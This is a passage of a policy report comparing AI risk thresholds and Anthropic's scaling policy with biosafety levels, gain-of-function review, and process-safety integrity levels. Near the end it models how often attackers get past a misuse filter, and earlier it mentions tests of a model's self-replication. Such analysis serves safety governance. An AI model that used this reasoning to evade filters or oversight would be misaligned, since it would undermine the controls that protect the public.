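The maximum limits in that survey differ by a factor of a million, so a company that looked to other industries would still have a wide choice of thresholds. Even the British and Dutch lines for large accidents differ by a factor of ten thousand at 1,000 deaths. IAPS concluded that a government or industry body should eventually standardise the thresholds.

### What governments did with their own promise

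In Seoul, the ministers had planned to do part of this work by identifying thresholds for severe risk with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* described a firmer promise, reporting that the governments had committed to developing shared risk thresholds and would agree on them collectively. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* was closer to the text, announcing that countries had signed up to develop proposals.

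The Paris summit produced no common thresholds, though it included the OECD's session on the subject. Its closing declaration set no limit on risk, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

Two sets of rules have since made thresholds a more formal requirement, though both let companies choose their own. According to the extracts in METR's comparison, the EU's code of practice calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

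The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, takes another approach. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had already signed the Seoul commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

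Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems. Mascellino's description does not mention a threshold or tolerable or intolerable risk.

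The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on verification. In Seoul, companies agreed to let outsiders probe their models for dangers and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", but they did not agree to have an outside auditor check whether their controls work. The accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which could in time include a limit on risk. Until they set one, an auditor can report that a company's controls work as intended but has no agreed limit for judging the remaining risk.

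## Biosafety levels and gain-of-function oversight as models for capability thresholds

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published the first company policy built on capability thresholds. Anthropic (2023) described the policy's "AI safety levels" as "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards", the four grades of laboratory containment for work with dangerous organisms. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the UK government, repeats the comparison. Anthropic thus put the origin of its levels in writing, which the Seoul drafters did not do for the word "intolerable".

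### How a laboratory assigns an organism to a level

The American biosafety standards appear in a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have published since 1984. Each biosafety level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand-washing, no food |
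| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; filtered cabinets for work that could create splashes or aerosols |
| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All open handling inside cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets; an isolated zone; a shower on leaving |

To choose a biosafety level (BSL), a laboratory starts with the organism's risk group. NIH sorts organisms into four groups by how serious a disease they cause in healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. The laboratory then considers the planned work, including the amount of material and the chance of creating an aerosol. For example, HIV is in the third group, but technicians can test patients' blood for it at BSL-2, while growing the virus in large quantities requires BSL-3.

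For work with genetically modified material, the lead scientist proposes a biosafety level and an institutional biosafety committee reviews it. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The level also determines how quickly the institution must report an accident. According to NIH (2026), the institution must immediately report a clear exposure at BSL-2 and even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

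The biosafety level system does not require anyone to estimate a probability, and no rule sets an acceptable number of escapes per year for a BSL-3 laboratory. Escapes happened in 2003 and 2004, when the SARS virus infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Taipei laboratory was a BSL-4 facility. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one.

### The AI Safety Levels of 2023

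Anthropic's policy concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An event counted only if an AI model directly caused it and it would not have happened without the model. The lowest level, ASL-1, was for models that obviously posed no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's Claude 2. A model needed ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests of its ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

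Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison has a weakness, because the highest biosafety levels cover specific, existing pathogens, while the higher AI levels covered systems that nobody had built. A virologist who assigns Ebola to BSL-4 can consult records of past outbreaks, but Anthropic had to decide on precautions for abilities it had never observed.

| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels in 2023 |
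|---|---|---|
| What the level grades | Containment for particular work with an organism | Safeguards and, informally, the models that need them |
| Who assigns it | The lead scientist and the institution's committee, using federal classifications | Anthropic |
| Evidence for a higher level | Severity of disease, route of infection, available treatment, planned procedure | Tests of dangerous abilities during and after training |
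| Who can stop the work | The committee, the institution or the funding agency | Anthropic's management, under a policy its board can change |

Anthropic took its system of levels from biosafety, but many of the safeguards it required were closer to biosecurity. Biologists use "biosafety" for preventing accidents and "biosecurity" for protecting against theft and misuse. In the United States, a separate federal programme regulates who may possess the most dangerous biological agents. At each level, Anthropic required one set of safeguards for storing a model and another for letting people use it. It called the first set "containment", but at ASL-3 these measures were mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights.

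The two systems also relied on different evidence to assign a higher level. An organism's risk group depends largely on its known effects on people, whereas Anthropic had to detect a new ability before it became dangerous, in a model that was still changing. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that an equally capable model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Its tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and it promised to run them after every fourfold increase. A model that just missed the trigger on one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which left a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4).

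If a model triggered a test before the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down access to its weights, and executives including the chief executive and the head of security would decide whether to delete them. No outsider had a say in that decision. In biology, by contrast, a biosafety committee has outside members, and an institution that ignores NIH's biosafety rules can lose its funding. The difference is smaller for private laboratories, since those rules bind only the institutions NIH funds.

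### What became of the levels

Anthropic dismantled the scheme in stages, which are listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it restricted the term "ASL" to sets of safeguards and introduced a separate term, "capability thresholds", for the abilities that required them. This brought the usage closer to biology, where a level describes the laboratory rather than the microbe. Anthropic also stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, and replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. In its account of the first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer.

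The March 2025 change weakened the analogy more. Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the one below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A few standard grades are useful for laboratories because one building has to serve many different organisms, but an AI company can match each safeguard to a particular danger. For example, a model that is good at biology may need strict filters on biological questions but no new safeguards in other areas.

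Two months later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but had not established that it did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force still gave no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since July, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe only the safeguards on existing models. For future models, Anthropic found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and now asks what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. It has kept the capability threshold, however, and still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to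 make known chemical or biological weapons.

The rewrite also narrowed Anthropic's commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the earlier promise as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum that accompanied the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, though readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself. The company now says it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because less careful developers would set the pace if it paused. It commits to delay only when it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. A biological laboratory has no comparable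 exemption when a rival laboratory is careless.

### Deciding which experiments to allow

Biosafety levels specify how to contain an experiment, but not whether it should be done. American officials faced that question in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties.

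In 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results could readily be misused. A federally funded project needed special review if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. A companion policy in 2014 made research institutions responsible for identifying such projects.

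In the summer of 2014, CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers at NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until officials had assessed the risks and benefits of the research and adopted a policy. It stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

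### Estimating deaths per laboratory-year

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated the pandemic risk from laboratory work on highly transmissible flu strains. From federal records, they calculated about two accidental infections per 1,000 years of BSL-3 laboratory work. They put the chance that an infection with such a strain would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of between 1 in 10,000 and roughly 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. After accounting for how many people such a pandemic might infect and kill, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. The lower figure is equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of 20 million deaths, and the higher one to a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1.4 billion.

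Fouchier replied in 2015 that these numbers did not apply to laboratories like his. His staff worked under stricter conditions than ordinary BSL-3, with vaccination, protective suits and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He reduced the estimated risk for each precaution and calculated that such an accident would occur about once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that he had little evidence for how large the reductions should be. Multiplying the reductions together also assumed that the precautions fail independently.

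NIH had meanwhile hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to make the official assessment. In its 2016 report, Gryphon mostly avoided absolute probabilities because data on human error in laboratories were so poor, and instead compared modified strains with natural ones. It found that most of the manipulations it examined would add little to the risk of a pandemic, but that a few, such as making coronaviruses more transmissible, could add a great deal. It also found that some experiments had benefits that safer methods could not easily provide, such as developing animal models for testing treatments. The government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

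In a 2017 paper on existential risk and biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie nevertheless used Gryphon's work to estimate an absolute risk, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly chance of an accidental pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
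| Gryphon, as read by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | All such research in the US | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Fouchier | His own laboratory | About 1 in 33 billion |

The first two estimates are closer than the bitter debate suggests. If ten American laboratories did this work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply a national risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year, so the bottom of their range would meet the top of Gryphon's. Fouchier's estimate is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's by a factor of at least three million. All of them were writing about viruses that scientists had studied for years.

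A numerical tolerance would not have settled the argument. HSE's limit for large accidents, extended far beyond the industrial sites it was meant for, would permit an event with 20 million deaths about once in two billion years. A single laboratory would exceed this limit by a factor of 200,000 on Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, but would fall well within it on Fouchier's. The result depends on which estimate is used, and no limit within the usual range would change that. An AI company would face the same problem if it estimated the chance of a pandemic caused with its model's help.

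### From the 2017 framework to the 2026 ban

The government ended the pause in December 2017 with a new review framework. If a funding agency expected a project to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the proposal to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services before funding it. To qualify, the pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years. Such research may be rare, or the agencies may seldom have looked hard for it.

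After 2020, the gap in the definition was obvious, because Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but still caused a global disaster. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board wanted to extend review to pathogens without a high fatality rate. Stanford CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens* describes a similar call for a reset, published in *Science*.

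In May 2024 the White House combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into one policy with longer lists. More studies would need review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He considered it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about risky projects.

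The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some experts called the order's wording vague and too broad. In June, NIH told researchers how it would terminate or suspend affected work (*Implementation Update*, 2025). NIH suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

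The replacement took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps seven effects very similar to those of 2012 but drops the list of agents. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Federal agencies may not fund a project with any biological agent if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of the seven effects and the result could seriously harm society.

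A project that only might have such an effect goes through three stages of review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the definition applies. A committee of at least five experts at the institution then weighs the risks and benefits with the scientist, and a single national panel of officials and specialists makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The scientist must also submit a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and cannot instead submit a plan for doing the dangerous version safely. In AI policy terms, the ban is therefore a red line, whereas the 2017 framework was a threshold that triggered review and extra safeguards.

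The new system was still incomplete in late November 2026. The government had given funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance, although another passage of the same policy allows 180. NIH was keeping previously identified research on hold until its own requirements were ready, according to the notices collected in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, which run to mid-November. NIH had also drafted a replacement for its general biosafety rules. The draft, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biohazards, not just genetically modified material, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

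### Who applied pathogen oversight to AI

Anthropic cited the biosafety levels in 2023, but not gain-of-function review. Mainly biosecurity specialists have linked that review to AI. In 2022, before Anthropic had a scaling policy, the federal advisory board was discussing software that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster. In the 2024 policy, officials encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational models that could help design dangerous pathogens, which extended the institutional committee's role directly to AI.

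*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, published in 2025 by Jaspreet Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, is the fullest proposal. They adapted the phrase "dual use research of concern" and argued that decades of experience with risky experiments should guide the testing of AI models trained on biological data. Inglesby, who had helped estimate the deaths per laboratory-year, was a co-author. As in the older system, a model would draw scrutiny for what it might enable, such as a more transmissible virus, and testing would take place before release, while safeguards could still make a difference. They wanted evaluators to concentrate on abilities that could lead to pandemic-scale harm, much as the 2017 framework had singled out a few experiments from the rest of virology.

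Jackson and colleagues' account of intolerable risk also draws on this oversight. Most company policies other than Anthropic's resemble biosafety rules but have no other clear connection to them. Nearly all of these policies define thresholds by what a model could enable and test before release, but these are natural choices for anyone worried about misuse. GovAI credits frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU, so biosafety may have influenced those laws indirectly.

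The US government has since become more cautious about extending the rules to software. The July 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor AI in biology instead. The policy defines dangerous results, but it gives AI developers no threshold for when a model is too good at designing them.

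### Objections and replies

These rules give little guidance on how much risk is acceptable. Under the 2026 policy, an experiment has the potential for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood", rather than consider it possible but highly unlikely. The phrase is as vague as the "unlikely" that Campos criticised in Anthropic's policy. Process-safety engineers also use four grades, but attach a failure rate to each.

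Defenders of panel review can point to the dispute over Fouchier's experiments, where risk estimates differed by a factor of millions. With that much disagreement, a numerical limit gives a false sense of precision, while a panel can at least reject an experiment that looks reckless. This is a good argument for using judgment, but it doesn't justify hiding how the panel reached its decision. If the panel published its members' rough estimates, outsiders could see whether it treated similar projects alike.

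Lists of agents are easy to apply, but they can't include pathogens that have yet to appear, and a fixed list of AI abilities would miss any that nobody had anticipated. Defining danger by its effects avoids this gap but makes the rule less clear. Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter rules, told reporters that the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere between too permissive and too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy will hold back preparation for future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it gave up fixed tests in 2024, partly because they might miss new risks. A developer could combine the two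 approaches, with a short list of abilities that always trigger safeguards and a general duty to look for others.

AI companies have copied almost all of the self-assessment that weakens gain-of-function oversight. The scientist who wants to do an experiment decides first whether it needs review, and for years the agency that wanted to fund it decided next. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research* noted in 2024 that some researchers wanted an independent agency to make these decisions for this reason. The 2026 policy goes partway towards this. Each year, the national panel may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that the rules did not apply, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false declaration. Anthropic has added outside reviewers for its risk reports, who may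 publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

Finally, a laboratory can keep a virus behind sealed doors, but a company makes money from a model by giving people access to it, and biosafety levels don't cover access for millions of customers. Anyone who obtains the weights can also copy them perfectly at almost no cost. Anthropic's separate rules for storage and use partly addressed these problems, since a model on the company's own servers remains under its control even while the public uses it. The rules offer little help once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

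In 2005 scientists rebuilt the extinct virus of the 1918 flu pandemic from its genetic sequence, and anyone can copy a published sequence as easily as a file. Laboratory security can't prevent that copying, so governments have turned to the step where a sequence becomes a physical organism. From July 2027, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined a call for Congress to make screening of DNA orders mandatory. Screening could stop some people from using a model's advice to build a pathogen, even if no one controlled the model any longer. It would not stop a cyberattack, which can be carried out entirely in software.

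## Process safety and safety integrity levels as a model for graded assurance

Process-safety engineers use four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), to specify how reliable a protective function in a chemical plant or refinery must be. An example of a protective function is an automatic valve that shuts off the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high. Engineers work out the required level from how often the company or its regulator will tolerate an accident.

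Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, an international standard first published in the late 1990s. It covers functional safety, the protection provided by electrical, electronic and programmable systems that respond to danger. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether a system has made risk as low as reasonably practicable.

### From a tolerable accident to a shutdown function

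Engineers usually start with a hazard and operability study. Specialists in the plant's design, operation and maintenance divide the plant into sections and combine properties such as flow, pressure and temperature with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "more pressure", they ask what could overpressurise a vessel, what would happen next and which safeguards already exist. In *Functional Safety*, a chapter of course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) gives the example of a vessel that separates gas from liquid. If its outlet valve closes by mistake, pressure builds up and the vessel may explode.

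The company then needs a maximum tolerable frequency for the explosion. The offshore oil and gas industry often allows the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for each event that could cause such a loss is typically ten times stricter.

Engineers use layers of protection analysis, a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, to check whether existing safeguards are enough. For each possible cause of an accident, they multiply its frequency by the probability that each layer fails, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. They assume that the ordinary control system reduces the frequency by at most a factor of ten, because it isn't built to the standard for safety functions, and that it provides no reduction when its own failure is the cause.

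In the following hypothetical example, whose total matches one of Lundteigen's, the company tolerates an explosion once in 10,000 years.

| Cause of high pressure | Frequency | Control system fails to correct it | Relief valve fails to open | Resulting explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control system closes the outlet valve by mistake | 1 in 10 years | No credit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 years |
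| Pipe downstream is blocked | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 years |
| Both causes together | | | | 1 in 833 years |

The risk is twelve times too high. The company can reduce it enough by adding an automatic shutdown function that fails at most one time in twelve when needed (0.0001 ÷ 0.0012 = 0.083). That failure probability falls within SIL 1, which covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. If the company tolerated an explosion only once in 100,000 years, the function could fail at most one time in 120, which would put it in SIL 2.

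The level alone is too coarse a requirement. A function that fails almost one time in ten still qualifies for SIL 1, but it would allow an explosion about every 8,300 years, which is more often than the company tolerates. The engineers therefore also have to specify the failure probability. Lundteigen chooses 1 in 20, which reduces the frequency to one explosion in 16,667 years.

### The four bands

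The standard's measure of reliability depends on how often the plant needs the function. If the function is needed less than once a year on average, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
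| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

SIL 4, the strictest band for functions in continuous use, covers failure rates from one in a billion to one in 100 million per hour. One in a billion is also aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition, but there it is roughly the highest rate allowed, whereas for SIL 4 it is the lowest rate engineers consider achievable. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider such functions unrealistic to build and maintain. Railway signalling relies on it because few other systems can help prevent a collision.

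A SIL is a requirement that engineers derive from a risk threshold, not a risk threshold itself, because it does not set a limit on accidents. A function that fails once in 200 demands is in SIL 2. If it is the only protection, it allows one accident in 200 years at a plant that needs it once a year, and one in 2,000 years at a plant that needs it once a decade. The number of people an accident might kill matters only at an earlier stage, when the company decides what accident frequency to tolerate.

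### Similar grades in aircraft and cars

In a footnote to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) lists DAL and ASIL as other industries' terms for SIL. The three schemes serve similar purposes, but their grades are not interchangeable.

Aviation's design assurance levels (DALs) run from A to E and depend on the severity of the failure to which a piece of software or equipment could contribute. Level A is the strictest and covers catastrophic failures. Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with A the least strict. They depend on how badly a malfunction could injure people, how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Unlike the calculation for the vessel, neither scheme starts from the gap between a tolerable accident frequency and the frequency achieved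 with existing safeguards.

### Development practices for software

Valves wear out, and engineers can count how often a given type sticks. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Software engineers call such failures systematic. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development practices, which become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels, instead of a measured failure rate.

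For example, the standard highly recommends at all four levels a strongly typed programming language, which lets the compiler catch many errors. It highly recommends systematic checks on the error-prone parts of a language only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended practice has to explain why. Manufacturers turn these requirements into rules for their customers. ABB, which makes industrial controllers, lets engineers program one of its safety controllers with sequence charts for functions up to SIL 2, but not for SIL 3.

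SIL 3 requires a failure probability ten times lower than SIL 2, but a developer who follows the practices listed for SIL 3 has not shown that the program fails ten times less often. Testing can't establish the failure rate at the strictest levels, as Butler and Finelli calculated for flight software. A sceptic can conclude that the required probability means little for software. Lundteigen justifies the levels more modestly, on the grounds that engineers can use them to decide how much effort to put into design and checking, which they can't do from a failure probability alone.

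Specialists also disagree about whether it makes sense to give software a failure rate. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks trying to do so would distract from the design mistakes that cause the failures. However, even if a mistake is always present in the code, the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably, which is why Littlewood and Strigini could calculate a program's chance of running for another thousand hours without failing.

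The industry had a similar argument when programmable controllers began to replace electromechanical relays in the 1980s. Many engineers objected that software was opaque and too easy to change, and that its faults could stay hidden for a long time. The industry eventually answered with IEC 61508, and people now raise some of the same objections about AI.

### Where AI documents cite SILs

According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. The standard relies on a correct specification, but much of an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data. It also relies on a design simple enough for engineers to verify fully, and nobody can review a trained model's behaviour the way they review ordinary code.

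In 2024 ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published TR 5469, a technical report on using AI to develop, diagnose and carry out safety functions. They are now turning it into a standard. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, has published guidance on the same subject, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, with sections on verification and security. These documents explicitly apply functional safety to AI, but they cover AI that helps protect people from machines and set no limit on how dangerous a frontier model may be.

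Khlaaf connected SILs to general-purpose models in her 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Citing IEC 61508, she described the sequence from hazard analysis and tolerable risk to a safety function with a target SIL. She gave two reasons why this sequence is hard to apply to AI. Models fail in new and unpredictable ways, so nobody can quantify their failures as engineers do for control systems. Many techniques that create confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, also have no mature equivalent for machine learning. Developers design the learning process but don't determine what the model learns from it, so good development practice reveals less about the finished product than it does for ordinary software.

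Khlaaf and West printed the SIL table in 2025 as an example of how to express risk thresholds. This overstates what a SIL measures, since a SIL includes neither the severity of an accident nor the frequency of demands on the safety function. Their criticism of AI companies' safety cases is stronger. Google DeepMind had described a target for its safeguards that was based on a safety case. Khlaaf and West object that this reverses the order, because a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a threshold already set. The chemical company in the example likewise decided to tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years before it looked for a shutdown function.

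Other AI proposals draw on safety cases rather than SILs. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes six decades of their use, most notably in the nuclear, defence and car industries. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace them to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question reliance on design rules. Process safety is therefore a documented precedent for AI safety cases, but not for any particular grade or number used in them.

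Buhl and colleagues gave an example of what a safety case might have to prove, which was a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The limit on HSE's line for large accidents is 1 in 100,000 for the same number of deaths, so their example is a hundred times stricter. They also expect the argument to change as models improve. For a weak model, a developer can argue that it cannot cause a catastrophe. For a much more capable one, the developer has to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm. This resembles the increasing demands from SIL 1 to SIL 4, except that SILs rise with the required reliability of a safeguard, while the demands here rise with the model's capability.

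OpenAI's approach also resembles the process safety model. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

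The November document also describes "defense in depth", with sandboxes, monitoring and filters at different stages. This idea could have come from process safety or nuclear engineering, since both use layers of protection, and OpenAI had named nuclear power as a comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, among those that inform the company's approach. Khlaaf warns against confusing this kind of standard with an assessment of one system's risks.

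### Open-ended use and attackers

A SIL applies to a single safety function in a particular plant, not to the whole safety system that contains it. The function has a defined trigger, such as a pressure limit, and a defined action that makes the plant safe. Engineers can search a vessel for hazards systematically because only a few properties of its contents matter. General-purpose models have no comparable list of properties. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software around it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

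Khlaaf therefore wants developers to first define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She thinks trying to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task is as unproductive as certifying a "generic" vehicle would be in aviation.

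Buhl and colleagues disagree with Khlaaf about how narrow the scope must be, and think a safety case can cover a service that many people use in open-ended ways. This is plausible as long as the developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, because the argument then holds whatever users ask for. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to consider who will use it and how, so Khlaaf's objection becomes more serious as models improve.

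Attackers are a separate problem because they decide how often to test a safeguard. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 different requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, even without learning from the refusals. Khlaaf thinks a safety assessment can treat a threat as one kind of hazard, whereas ONR keeps security out of its numerical targets. Process engineers have to coordinate their work with a cybersecurity analysis, but this does not give them a probability for a determined attacker.

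### A misuse filter as a safety function

One reply is that AI developers don't need a SIL for a whole model, just as a refinery doesn't need one for the whole plant. They could treat a single safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, as a safety function. The filter has a trigger, an action and a safe outcome, in which the user gets no answer.

The first difficulty is choosing the unit of measurement. The hourly measure seems to apply to the filter on a popular service, because the filter works all the time. If 100 dangerous requests reach the filter every hour and each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the filter has to miss fewer than one in 10 million of these requests to qualify even for SIL 1. But most misses would not lead to an attack, so a more useful measure would be how often the filter fails against a group that seriously tries to get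 help, counting all of the group's requests as one demand.

Suppose one such group appears every two years, and the developer tolerates one successful attack in 10,000 years. The model's own training to refuse is like the plant's ordinary control system, so it counts for at most a tenfold reduction. If one in ten groups that get help would succeed, the expected frequency without the filter is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 per year. To meet the developer's target, the filter may fail against at most one group in 50, which is within the SIL 1 range.

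This result depends heavily on a guess about how many of the groups that got help would succeed. If only one in 100 would, the filter could fail against one in five groups and would not need a SIL. If all of them would, it could fail against only one in 500, which is SIL 2. A refinery has records of how often its valves stick, but nobody has comparable records of groups that tried to build a weapon with a model's help.

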